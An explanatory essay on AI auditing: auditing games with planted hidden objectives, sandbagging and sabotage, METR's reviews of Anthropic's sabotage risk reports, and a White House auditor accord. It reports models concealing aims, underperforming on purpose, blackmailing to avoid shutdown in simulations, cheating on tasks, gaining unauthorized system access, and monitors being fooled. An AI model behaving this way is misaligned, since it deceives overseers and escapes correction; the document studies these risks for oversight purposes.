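Outside testers struggle to do even current evaluations well. In July 2026, some told Axios for *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that they had far less time with models before release than they used to, in some cases days instead of weeks. Several testers often share one connection to a model, with a usage cap. Larger tests also need more computing power, and some need expensive materials. Chris Canal, head of the testing company EquiStamp, said that a harder cybersecurity test would require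 unpublished software flaws, which can cost $50,000 to $100,000 each.

These limits affect both kinds of evaluation. With a few days and a cap on use, testers can't try many ways of drawing out an ability, so they are more likely to miss it. They also have less time to build realistic scenarios or to compare how a model behaves when it suspects a test and when it doesn't.

METR's evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1 is an example of how testers compensate. Anthropic gave METR access to the model for 10 business days, with its reasoning visible. METR (2026) ran a small number of tests but relied mainly on background knowledge and information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR (2026) also based its conclusions about Mythos 5.2 mainly on one research task and what Anthropic had told it. This is probably better than drawing conclusions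 from a few hurried tests, since a developer knows far more about its model than an outsider can learn in two weeks. But the evaluation then depends on the developer's honesty, which outsiders can't establish by testing the model.

METR did both evaluations without pay and disclosed that Anthropic could review and edit its summaries before METR approved the final text. Unlike Gujarat's auditors, METR had no fee to lose, but it could still lose access, because developers choose whether to let outsiders test unreleased models. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that testers therefore "have to stay on their good side", and he thought the short deadlines and limited access came from the same problem.

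## Auditing AI models with known, planted flaws

Developers seldom disclose systems with known faults, so researchers who want to measure an audit's false-pass rate have to create flawed models themselves. In an auditing game, one group trains a flaw into a model, and another group tries to find it without knowing what it is. The game tests an AI audit in the same way that covert tests check an airport checkpoint.

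### A model with a hidden aim

Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic described the best-known auditing game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). The flaw they planted involves reward models, which score a language model's answers during training so that it learns to give high-scoring ones. If a reward model has a bias, say in favor of recipes with chocolate, the language model may learn to aim for high scores instead of what the user wants. Marks and colleagues trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to have this aim and conceal it.

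*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) outlines the original model's training and replicates it on a freely available model. The model first learned from invented documents describing 52 biases of reward models. It then practiced exploiting most of these biases, and finally learned not to reveal its aim under questioning. The rebuilt model also exploited the few biases left out of the practice, which suggests that it had acquired a general aim and not just a list of habits.

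Someone chatting with the original model would see only its habits, such as putting chocolate into every recipe and asking for tips. To win, a team had to name the single aim behind dozens of these habits. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams succeeded.

People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. AI agents can start afresh every time, which makes it easier to compare different kinds of access. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools found the planted aim in 13% of attempts. Combining the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. The training-data search and the interpretability tools mattered most for success. Anthropic had used the same game while developing the agent, so these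 rates may overstate the agent's ability.

Auditing success depended heavily on access to the training data. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains that the earlier interpretability tools worked by helping auditors trace the odd habits back to the documents that caused them. Without the training data, AI auditors succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. A new tool that translates a model's internal activity into sentences raised the rate to 12–15%. An outside tester who can only chat with a model would therefore have little chance of finding an aim like this one.

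### What three successes in four can show

With three successes in four attempts, the 95% confidence interval for the true detection rate runs from about 19% to 99%. At least three of the four teams would succeed about one time in 40 if each had only a 19% chance of success, and at least one would fail about as often if each had a 99.4% chance.

The four teams also examined the same model. Even 400 teams would have shown only how often people find that particular aim. To estimate how often an audit misses flaws in general, researchers have to plant many different ones. If an audit misses a share *m* of them, its chance of finding all *n* planted flaws is:

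P(finds all *n*) = (1 − *m*)^*n*

If auditors miss 5% of planted flaws, they have a 4.6% chance of finding all 60. Auditors who do find all 60 can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that they miss no more than about 5% of flaws of that kind. To lower that limit to 1%, they would have to find all of about 300 planted flaws.

Repeated runs on the same flaw aren't independent tests. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026) tested whether a language model could find flaws that researchers had planted in programs that predict patients' outcomes. The model found the flaw in 69 of 72 runs, but those runs covered only 24 flawed programs, each audited three times, and the three runs always agreed. The study therefore counted 23 successes in 24, which gives a confidence interval of 80% to 99% for the detection rate. If the 72 runs had been independent, the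 interval would have been about 88% to 99%. The one flaw the model missed was the smallest of its type, so a sample with more small flaws might have produced a lower rate.

### Fifty-six models with 14 planted behaviors

AuditBench, a more varied collection by Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, contains 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviors, such as flattering users, inventing citations about AI safety or favoring Russia's geopolitical interests. The researchers planted each behavior in four versions of the model, using different training methods. An AI agent then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses per investigation, and one correct guess counted as a success.

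With chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool, which had a second AI model write varied prompts for the model under investigation, raised this to 58%. Tools that examine a model's internal activity helped somewhat on the easiest models and made results slightly worse on those with stronger training against confessing.

The agent's results varied widely around these averages. Across all tools, it succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest type of model and 22.2% on the hardest, although both types had the same 14 behaviors. With chat alone, it spotted an excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a habit of deferring to users who are wrong in only 17 of 64. When the researchers added summaries of automated test conversations, it spotted the deference in 41 runs but the animal welfare concern in only 37. The agent had begun to follow the summaries instead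 of exploring for itself.

A tool can therefore find good evidence and still make an audit worse. One technique, meant to make models more honest, often led them to falsely confess to misbehavior. The agent followed these false leads, and its success rate fell to 22.3%.

All 56 models had a planted behavior, so the success rates don't show how often the agent would report a flaw in a model that has none. An agent allowed ten guesses has little reason to leave out doubtful ones.

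### Models that underperform on purpose

In AISI's *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a red team of three or four people prepared five models for auditors to examine. Two of the models sandbagged, meaning they did worse on some tests than they could have. The other three did not, but the red team gave two of these harmless oddities, such as overusing double negatives or switching languages, to confuse the auditors.

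The auditors, or blue team, spent 160 person-hours reading test records, trying different prompts and examining the models' internal activity. They classified one model correctly. They put the chance of sandbagging above 90% for each of the three models that were not sandbagging, and they would have released only one model, which was sandbagging.

In a second phase, the blue team got 80 more hours and permission to train the models. Training on one correct example of a test question exposed the sandbagger that they had been ready to release. But they dropped their correct suspicion of the other sandbagger and ended up judging only two of the five models correctly, fewer than the average of 2.5 expected from coin tosses.

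Later analysis showed that training on a single example from the relevant test restored the full performance of both sandbaggers. This training also raised the scores of some models that were not sandbagging, so it is better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. Removal may be enough for a developer who wants to know what a model can do. The AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* argues that detection still matters, because a model that sandbags may be deceptive in other ways. The institute also notes that its most promising methods need deeper access than outside evaluators often get.

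The game was small, with one blue team, and Taylor and colleagues say it can't provide quantitative detection rates. But the game does show how much a result can depend on the red team. In a practice round, where the red team made only a token effort, reading records and trying prompts mostly worked.

### Counting false alarms

The blue team's false alarms in the AISI game could be detected only because the game included models that were not sandbagging. If it had included only the two sandbaggers, a team that accused every model would have scored two out of two.

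*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which Anthropic used five models, two of them sound. The other three had learned to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code, but had not learned to hide it from auditors. An AI agent tested the models. The researcher who reviews the results in Anthropic's real audits did so here, and he classified all five models correctly within two hours.

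The agent alone identified only one of the three saboteurs. It had flagged nearly all the incriminating conversations with the other two, but these were lost in averages and summaries of thousands of transcripts. The researcher found them by reading the highest-scoring transcripts. This favors human reviewers, at least when they are experts and know where to look.

Developers increasingly use AI for safety research, and a model with bad aims could corrupt the results. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026) used a related game to test whether people could catch such sabotage. A human expert, playing the part of the model, carried out ten projects honestly and produced 12 sabotaged versions. Twenty-five auditors then had 90 minutes to check each record, with AI assistance and as much computing power as they wanted.

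The auditors did little better than chance. If they had flagged every record they thought at least 54% likely to be sabotaged, they would have caught 51% of the sabotaged records and wrongly flagged 31% of the unsabotaged ones. With a 30% threshold, they would have caught 82% but wrongly flagged 73%.

The table shows how informative a pass was in the games that included clean items. A model passes if the auditors put the chance of a flaw at 50% or less, and a research record passes if they put it below 54%.

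| Game | Clean items that passed | Flawed items that passed | Likelihood ratio of a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor and colleagues, first phase | 0 of 3 | 1 of 2 | 0 |
| Taylor and colleagues, second phase | 1 of 3 | 1 of 2 | 0.67 |
| Treutlein and colleagues | 2 of 2 | 0 of 3 | No upper limit |
| Shenoy and colleagues | 69% | 49% | 1.4 |

A ratio below 1 means a pass was evidence against the model. But the ratios in the first three rows come from only five models each and could easily be due to chance. Even the perfect score of Treutlein and colleagues is compatible with a detection rate as low as 37% or a false-alarm rate as high as 78%, each at 95% confidence. The last row draws on 104 audits, but of only 22 records. A pass there would raise the chance that a record is honest from 50% to 58%.

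False alarms matter more when flaws are rare. Shenoy and colleagues calculate that if 1% of research records were sabotaged, about 1.6% of the records auditors flagged would actually be sabotaged. Investigators would have to check about 60 flagged records to find one that was sabotaged, and they would probably stop taking the flags seriously long before then.

Researchers also have to make sure that the clean items have no faults. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), a study of AI audits of scientific code and data, found that several apparent false alarms were correct, because the items had faults that the researchers had not noticed. The researchers caught some of these faults only by reading every flag on a supposedly clean item. Otherwise, they would have counted these correct flags as the auditor's errors.

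### Finding one flaw and missing the next

An auditor who finds one flaw in a system may have missed others. The 12 sabotaged records contained 33 acts of sabotage. On average, auditors fully identified a given act 17% of the time and missed it completely 74% of the time. In one record, four of five auditors fully identified one serious act of sabotage and the fifth partly identified it, but none noticed two others that were just as serious, so fixing only the one they found would have left the research unsound.

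More auditors help, up to a point. Shenoy and colleagues gave half credit for partly correct answers, and the average score was 22%. Taking the best answers from the three to six audits of each record raised it to 47%. But someone would still have to tell the right answers from the wrong ones, and for 16 of the 33 records, no audit found even part of the answer.

AI auditors may already be better than people at finding planted sabotage. Claude Fable 5.1 fully identified 32% of the acts of sabotage, even though, unlike the human auditors, it couldn't run experiments. With so few projects, the difference between the AI and human results could be due to chance. The models also found some acts that every human missed, so a team that uses both should miss fewer.

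### Are planted flaws realistic?

Critics object that planted flaws may be easier or harder to find than those that arise by accident. There is good evidence that the way researchers plant a flaw affects how easy it is to find. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 models with planted traits. Comparing each model with the original revealed the subject of its finetuning, even while it processed unrelated text. Ordinary training covers many subjects at once and would leave much weaker traces, so tools that read these traces may look better when tested on planted flaws than in a real audit.

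*The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) tested the objection by planting the same traits in different ways. The traits were harmless, such as a preference for Italian food or a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. The researchers adjusted the training so that the versions of each model showed the trait about equally often. The success of four interpretability tools still varied widely from one version to the next. The trait was often harder to find when the researchers had mixed it into the model's ordinary training, which is closer to how a real flaw would arise. The models were small, but the result undermines any detection rate based on a single training method.

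However, realism doesn't always make a flaw harder to find. *How to train your model organism* (2026) planted biases in models for clinical use. Models with a gender bias revealed less of it if they had kept more of the original model's conversational quality, but models with a racial bias revealed more of it if they were more accurate at their task.

The attempt to repeat Anthropic's original game shows the same sensitivity. Marks and colleagues had found two prompting methods that drew out information about the biases in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues found that both rates fell almost to zero on the rebuilt model.

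One reply is to test tools on many kinds of planted flaws, as AuditBench allows, and trust only the tools that work on most of them. Another is that a biased test can still be informative if the direction of the bias is known. If planted flaws are easier to find than natural ones, the miss rate in a game is a minimum for real audits. An audit that fails on planted flaws is then inadequate, but success is only weak evidence that it would find natural ones. Treutlein and colleagues accordingly claim only that their audit would probably catch a model that openly sabotaged the company.

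It isn't always clear whether planted flaws are easier or harder to catch than natural ones. The AI Security Institute's red team set out to fool the auditors, so its sandbagging models, which were trained to underperform on purpose, may have been harder to catch than a model that started sandbagging by accident. The institute suggests that a truly deceptive model would have to reason about when to underperform, which could give it away. That is less reassuring now that models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, and a model that recognizes an audit could behave well until it ends. But a deliberately planted flaw is the right thing to test if the worry is a dishonest developer who trains a model to cheat on tests.

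### Problems that nobody planted

The best reply to the objection is that the same tools have found real problems. Anthropic built an agent that holds hundreds of conversations with a model and picks out worrying ones for people to review. It found seven of ten planted behaviors in test models. Anthropic then used it on Claude 4, where it flagged behaviors nobody had planted, which the company described in its system card.

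The tool that turns internal activity into sentences also helped explain why early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) report that the tool's output pointed to a fixation on the idea that the user's first language was not English. This led them to training data in which only the questions had been translated into English, not the answers. The tool's output sometimes contains made-up details, so they checked it by other means.

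The second case is better evidence that the tool can explain a fault than that it can detect one, since anyone could see that the answers were in Russian. Neither case gives a miss rate, because nobody knows how many natural faults the tools overlooked.

Auditors could estimate that number by comparing independent audits, much as biologists estimate an animal population by catching animals twice. Suppose one audit finds 20 faults in a model and another finds 15, of which 10 are the same. The second audit found half of the first one's faults, so if it finds half of all faults, there are 30 in total, including five that both audits missed. The estimate assumes that all faults are about equally easy to find. In the sabotage experiment they weren't, since every auditor at least partly identified a couple of the 33, while 16 were not identified by anyone. When faults differ that much, two audits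 tend to find the same easy ones, and the estimate of what they missed will be too low.

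## Anthropic's sabotage risk reports and METR's reviews of them

Auditors can't know how many faults they have missed, so a developer that calls its model safe has to argue that any missed faults are unlikely to matter. Since October 2025, Anthropic has published several sabotage risk reports that make this argument about its own models, and METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, has published reviews of them. The reports are the closest thing in AI to the safety cases that British operators write for aircraft and oil platforms.

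### From oil platforms to AI companies

In March 2024 the researcher Joshua Clymer and three co-authors proposed that AI developers write safety cases too. They sorted the arguments a developer could make into four kinds: the model cannot cause a catastrophe, the controls around it would prevent one, the model would behave well even if it could do harm, and trustworthy AI advisers have judged it safe.

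Developers' policies have since adopted parts of this. In September 2025 Google DeepMind said it reviews safety cases before releasing models that reach its danger thresholds, and would do the same for some large internal deployments. Under OpenAI's April 2025 policy, staff report on a model's dangerous abilities and safeguards to an internal advisory group. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the protections required as models become more capable. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), the company's first, describes itself as practice for duties that this policy might later impose. Anthropic now publishes broader Risk Reports, which also cover automated research and biological and chemical weapons.

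### What the pilot report claimed

In its *Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Anthropic (2025) asked whether misaligned actions by its model Claude Opus 4, meaning actions in pursuit of aims its developer didn't intend, could contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. It excluded harm that people cause by misusing the model. Anthropic concluded that the risk was "very low, but not completely negligible", but gave no probability because its staff did not understand the dangers well enough to agree on one.

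The argument is that Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks, could not reliably hide what it was doing on them, and was unlikely to have dangerous goals that lasted from one conversation to the next. Such a model would probably give itself away before doing much damage, so fairly simple monitoring could contain it.

Anthropic then applied the claims to nine routes to harm. For each route, it estimated how many bad actions the model would need to take and how difficult they would be, and it rated the protections. The table shows four of the nine.

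| Route to harm | Bad actions needed | Difficulty | Strongest protection, with Anthropic's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing safety research badly on purpose | Many | Low | Lack of motive (strong) |
| Hiding security holes in code for later models to use | Few | High | Lack of motive, monitoring and ordinary security (all moderate) |
| Copying itself to an outside server | Few | High | Likely detection (strong) |
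| Leaking the company's secrets | Few | Low | Lack of motive (moderate) |

A model needs a lasting goal to carry out a plan that involves many bad actions, and an audit should detect that goal. If a plan involves difficult actions, the model will probably make a mistake. A leak requires neither persistence nor skill. Anthropic called it the least well controlled of the nine routes, though also the furthest from direct catastrophe.

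### What would have looked different if Opus 4 were dangerous

Anthropic cited test scores, informal use and the model's similarity to its predecessors as evidence that Opus 4 was unreliable. A more capable model would have scored higher unless it underperformed on purpose, which Anthropic thought very unlikely. It had trained the model hard to perform well, and ability had risen gradually from one model to the next, so a faked weakness would have required a sudden hidden leap. Anthropic also argued that a model had little to gain by looking weak, since it would get fewer opportunities. METR disagreed with that last argument because a model might have reason to mislead researchers about the trend while it waited for a better chance. The claim that Opus 4 was unreliable depends least on Anthropic's word, because METR had measured the model's abilities itself.

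For the claim about concealment, Anthropic again relied largely on the model's similarity to its predecessors and its unreliability at complex tasks, and added three tests. In one, called SHADE-Arena, the model had to do an ordinary task and a secret harmful one without a monitor noticing. When Opus 4 could write out its reasoning, it was completely unable to avoid mentioning the secret task. A model skilled at hiding would have left it out, unless the testers had failed to draw out that skill, and Anthropic admitted that it was not highly confident they had succeeded. The tests also concerned complicated plans, which a model doesn't need in order to leave a bad motive out of its reasoning.

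Anthropic based the claim about goals on an audit with well over a dozen kinds of test and hundreds of hours of human interaction. In extreme simulated situations, Opus 4 sometimes tried to blackmail people it believed were about to shut it down, but it nearly always openly described what it was doing. Anthropic reasoned that if the model were also scheming in subtler ways, the audit would have found some moderately subtle attempts.

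This audit would probably have caught a clumsy model with lasting bad goals, but a model that recognized tests and behaved well in them would have passed. Anthropic replied that Opus 4 showed clear signs of suspecting a test in about 5% of the automated audit conversations, and that its behavior changed little when it did. Anthropic added that the audit's methods had found the planted flaws in both of the auditing games it had run. METR thought those flaws were so broad and easy to trigger that finding them was weak evidence that the methods would find rare or subtle ones.

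The claims about monitoring are the hardest for outsiders to check. Anthropic said that staff complaints, automated scans of coding sessions and code reviews had revealed nothing that contradicted the audit, but only Anthropic had those records. In 2026 a METR researcher spent weeks inside the company acting as a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled its monitors with modest effort (METR, 2026). The monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also been reading the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR therefore concluded that current models would find it very hard to evade the monitors, a conclusion that holds only as long as models write out their plans.

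The evidence about leaks is limited. Anthropic put Opus 4 in 11 scenarios where it found signs of severe wrongdoing at a fictional AI company, and ran each one ten times. The model never leaked anything. If the 110 runs were independent, the true leak rate in such situations is probably below 3%. But if all the runs of a scenario tend to go the same way, there were effectively only 11 tests, and the rate could be as high as 24%.

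Anthropic also listed events that would cast doubt on the report. One was a model failing less than half as often as Opus 4 on any of the sabotage tests. Another was a risky deployment in which fewer than 25 technical staff had a meaningful view of the model's behavior. Conditions this specific are rare in safety documents, and a later reader can check some of them. They also show how fast such a report goes out of date. When Anthropic published it on October 28, 2025, it had already released two newer models that the report did not cover, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5.

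### A wrong answer that METR's questions exposed

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed with the report's conclusion. The reviewers read the unredacted report, a draft internal review by Anthropic's stress-testing team, sample data from the audit, and written answers to their questions. They compared the public version with the full one and judged the redactions small and justified.

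METR also asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions. One was that training had not penalized the model for revealing bad intentions in its written reasoning. A model penalized for this might learn to leave bad intentions out of its written reasoning, so their absence would be weaker evidence that it had none. Anthropic first answered that this training pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated and found that the pressure might not have been negligible. The company revised the report, blamed internal miscommunication, and said that it had moved away from the practice in newer models.

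This is the best evidence that the reviews do more than reassure. Anthropic had apparently been wrong about its own training, on a point that supported two of its three main claims, and readers of the published report could not have found that out.

METR's checks on the other answers were weaker. It planned to interview employees who hadn't seen the company's answers, but had interviewed only one by the time it published. That employee's account contained no substantial inconsistencies. METR also could not verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computation had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models.

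An earlier draft of the review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues. The published version lists 3 and 9, largely because Anthropic improved the report. METR still thought that Opus 4 could be reasoning "instinctively" towards bad ends without writing it down, and that Anthropic was too confident that the model had not realized it was being audited. METR considered neither problem likely to change the conclusion, given how limited Opus 4 was.

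### Less room to argue from weakness

By February 2026 Anthropic had a much more capable model, Claude Opus 4.6, and could no longer rely as heavily on the model's incompetence to argue that the risk of sabotage was low. Its new report argued that the model's training was unlikely to produce dangerous goals, that Anthropic's audit had found none, and that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide them from such an audit. It also argued that limits on the model's hidden reasoning and long-term planning would make ambitious harm very difficult under the existing safeguards.

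METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) marked its agreement with the claim about hiding as "Uncertain". METR expected the model to recognize many of the artificial scenarios, and Anthropic had not studied in depth how this affected the model's behavior. METR also knew of minor misconduct that the audit had missed. On one set of long software tasks, Opus 4.6 had cheated in more than 10% of METR's runs.

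METR was also unimpressed by the main evidence that Opus 4.6's abilities were limited. Anthropic had asked 16 staff whether the model could be made into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Three first said that this was likely and two that it was already possible. All five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them, and Anthropic wrote that none of the 16 thought it could be done. The five may have misunderstood the question, but METR worried that the follow-up had put pressure on them. If Anthropic followed up only on the worrying answers, it could have corrected overestimates of the model's abilities but not underestimates.

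In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of the February Risk Report on the automation of research and development, and said that the report's evidence did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. Anthropic had again relied on a survey and counted a missing response as a negative one. METR nevertheless agreed with the conclusion based on other evidence.

| METR's review | Anthropic's conclusion | METR's main objection |
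|---|---|---|
| October 2025, Opus 4 | Agrees | The model might hide bad motives without reasoning about it in writing |
| March 2026, Opus 4.6 | Agrees | The audit may be too weak to rule out hidden goals |
| May 2026, automated research | Agrees | The report's evidence does not establish the conclusion |
| November 2026, automated research | Agrees that catastrophic risk was low | The models may already have crossed an early warning threshold |

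METR has accepted Anthropic's conclusion on catastrophic risk each time, which could mean that the models are safe or that METR is a lenient reviewer. METR's objections make leniency less likely, because a reviewer that mainly wanted to please Anthropic would be unlikely to call its evidence inadequate.

METR (2026) said in March that it would have been less confident in its agreement if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. In May it again cited evidence from after the model's release, and said that it would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. This later evidence did not exist when Anthropic was deciding whether to release the model. So METR's agreement supports the claim that Opus 4.6 was safe, but gives much less support to the claim that Anthropic knew this when it released the model.

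### The August 2026 report

On August 14, 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic added that the evidence could still plausibly support the old rating.

Such a change is hard to interpret. Seven weeks earlier, Anthropic (2026) had corrected its system card for Mythos 5, whose summary described the alignment risk as "low" when the main text rated it "very low". The ratings had no numbers or definitions attached, so few readers would have noticed the difference. Events can't easily refute either rating, since catastrophe is unlikely under both, so outsiders can only test the claims used to support them.

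Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August makes eight main claims about misalignment. The most important is probably that a severe hidden fault affecting the model's behavior everywhere is "very unlikely". Four lines of evidence support this: experience with earlier models, deliberate attempts to train bad models, a review of the training, and the audit. Anthropic thinks each alone makes such a fault only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". If the fault did exist, Anthropic thinks its safeguards would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

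Weak lines of evidence can add up to strong evidence if they are independent. Suppose a sound model always produces reassuring evidence, and a badly misaligned one does so a third of the time on each of the four lines. If the lines are independent, the combined likelihood ratio is 81. But if one bad model in ten would produce reassuring evidence on all four lines for a shared reason, the ratio falls to 9. Anthropic lists some possible shared reasons among the report's limitations. Models might be better at acting covertly than it believes, and might recognize tests more often than it believes.

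The report also includes facts that a company that only wanted to reassure people would have left out. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* covers one of them, that filters meant to block help with biological weapons had not run on the contractor chats for eleven months.

### Who pays METR, and who can stop it from publishing

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they examine or depend on it financially or operationally. METR relies on donations and was not paid for its evaluations of Mythos 5.1 and 5.2, which fits the financial part of that standard, but Anthropic has set the terms of METR's access each time.

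For the pilot, a nondisclosure agreement let Anthropic check METR's text before publication, and Anthropic made no changes. For the Opus 4.6 review, Anthropic could veto the whole document, a right that METR said it wanted to phase out. Anthropic did not use the veto, though METR reworded one minor point to reveal less about the model's training.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was the first review of the August report, and Anthropic still had a veto over it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions. They called the review relatively lightweight because they had worked only from the internal version of the report.

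In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a six-member METR team employee-like access. The team can use nearly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and Anthropic cannot veto the team's published risk analysis, according to 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. Anthropic can still redact confidential information, but METR can disclose that Anthropic has done so.

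The first results show that this access lets METR test Anthropic's conclusions, but that the public may see little of what METR learns. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models covered was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, disclosed that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers.

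That is a serious reason, since publishing the evidence might increase the risk METR was assessing. But readers still have to take METR's word for much of the argument. METR did list the important evidence it could not discuss, so readers know how much they are taking on trust. METR also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, which makes it a greater loss that other experts cannot examine it.

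Sharing records with an outsider can also turn up problems by accident. In July 2026, after scanning about 141,000 test transcripts, Anthropic reported three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the scan had missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident. Staff discovered the missing set in August while assembling material for METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious.

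### OpenAI, Google and Meta

METR's work with other developers has mostly taken different forms. When it evaluated GPT-5, METR gave OpenAI a similar list of assumptions to confirm. It also tested GPT-5.6 Sol before release and, according to its home page, briefly investigated how OpenAI's agents behaved when they broke into Hugging Face's systems.

The closest comparison is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment of whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might set up rogue deployments, in which copies of a model run without permission or oversight. METR wrote this assessment itself, which removes one weakness of the Anthropic reviews, where the company makes the case and METR responds to it. METR also said that, except where it noted otherwise, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. But participation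 was voluntary, so a company with something to hide could have declined.

### Has a report ever stopped a release?

No risk report is publicly known to have stopped a release. The pilot could not have done so, because Opus 4 had already been available for months. METR's review of Opus 4.6 was also published after the model's release. Anthropic said its policy didn't yet require the pilot report, because Opus 4 was below the relevant threshold.

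The best candidate is Model 2 in the August report, an unreleased system slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5. Anthropic said it had no plans to release the model. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, suggests several possible reasons: the model might be specialized for internal work, too dangerous to release, or likely to help competitors. Only the danger would make this a safety decision, and even then the report may have recorded the decision without causing it.

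Holding back a release would also do little about the danger these reports address. Anthropic wrote in the pilot that a substantial share of the risk comes from using models inside the company, where they get powerful access earliest. A report could prevent sabotage only if its findings could keep a model out of internal use. The August report describes a review before internal deployment, but Anthropic's own staff run the deployments, and outsiders have seen no such review end in a refusal.

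A skeptic can fairly say that Anthropic chooses the question, the timing and the reviewer. Before the August report, the company also changed two of the thresholds in its own policy that it judges its models against. Mowshowitz notes that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of Anthropic's board, can request an outside review of the report but had not done so, and he thinks it should next time. A reviewer chosen by the trust would at least not have been picked by the managers whose work it was judging.

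Anthropic's critics get many of their best arguments from its sabotage risk reports and METR's reviews of them. They can point to the five changed survey answers, the mistake about training and the 133 million unfiltered chats because Anthropic or METR published them. A company that keeps its safety case private may have made the same mistakes without anyone outside knowing.

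## The White House accord's external auditors and proposed assurance levels

Anthropic voluntarily invited METR to review its risk reports. On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) each promised to bring in an outside auditor or evaluator. President Trump signed the promise with them and published it as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, to mean AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*).

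### What the companies promised

The accord is one page long, excluding signatures. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces much of the text, in which the companies commit to "four layers of controls and audits". The accord set no dates for these layers, but the companies agreed on some dates at a December 3 meeting with the administration's AI task force, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post.

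| Layer | Task | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, in training and in use; keep them from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways | Announce a plan by December 31, 2026; have minimum standards by January 31, 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that problems get fixed | Form the team by December 31 |
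| External auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire the auditor by December 31 |
| Independent committee of the board | Oversee the other layers, receive their reports and make sure problems get fixed | Aim to meet by January 31 |

The controls must cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the clause about hacking followed incidents that three of the six companies had disclosed.

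The dates in the table cover hiring, planning and meeting. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*), so a company could meet every date before its auditor had examined anything.

The companies will also hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due. An experienced auditor could use that month to help a company write better standards, but an auditor who helps design the controls and then judges them is partly checking its own work. New York City's rules for bias audits of hiring tools exclude auditors who helped develop the tool. The accord has no similar rule.

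### What happens to a company that breaks its promise?

The accord contains no penalties, and Mascellino reports that it creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves, but the signatories wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time.

The task force took a sterner tone in October, when it told the companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. The warning may carry some weight, because a government has many ways to make life difficult for a company. But the accord's terms are so loose that a company would seldom need to break them. It could hire a friendly auditor, give that auditor very little access, and still comply.

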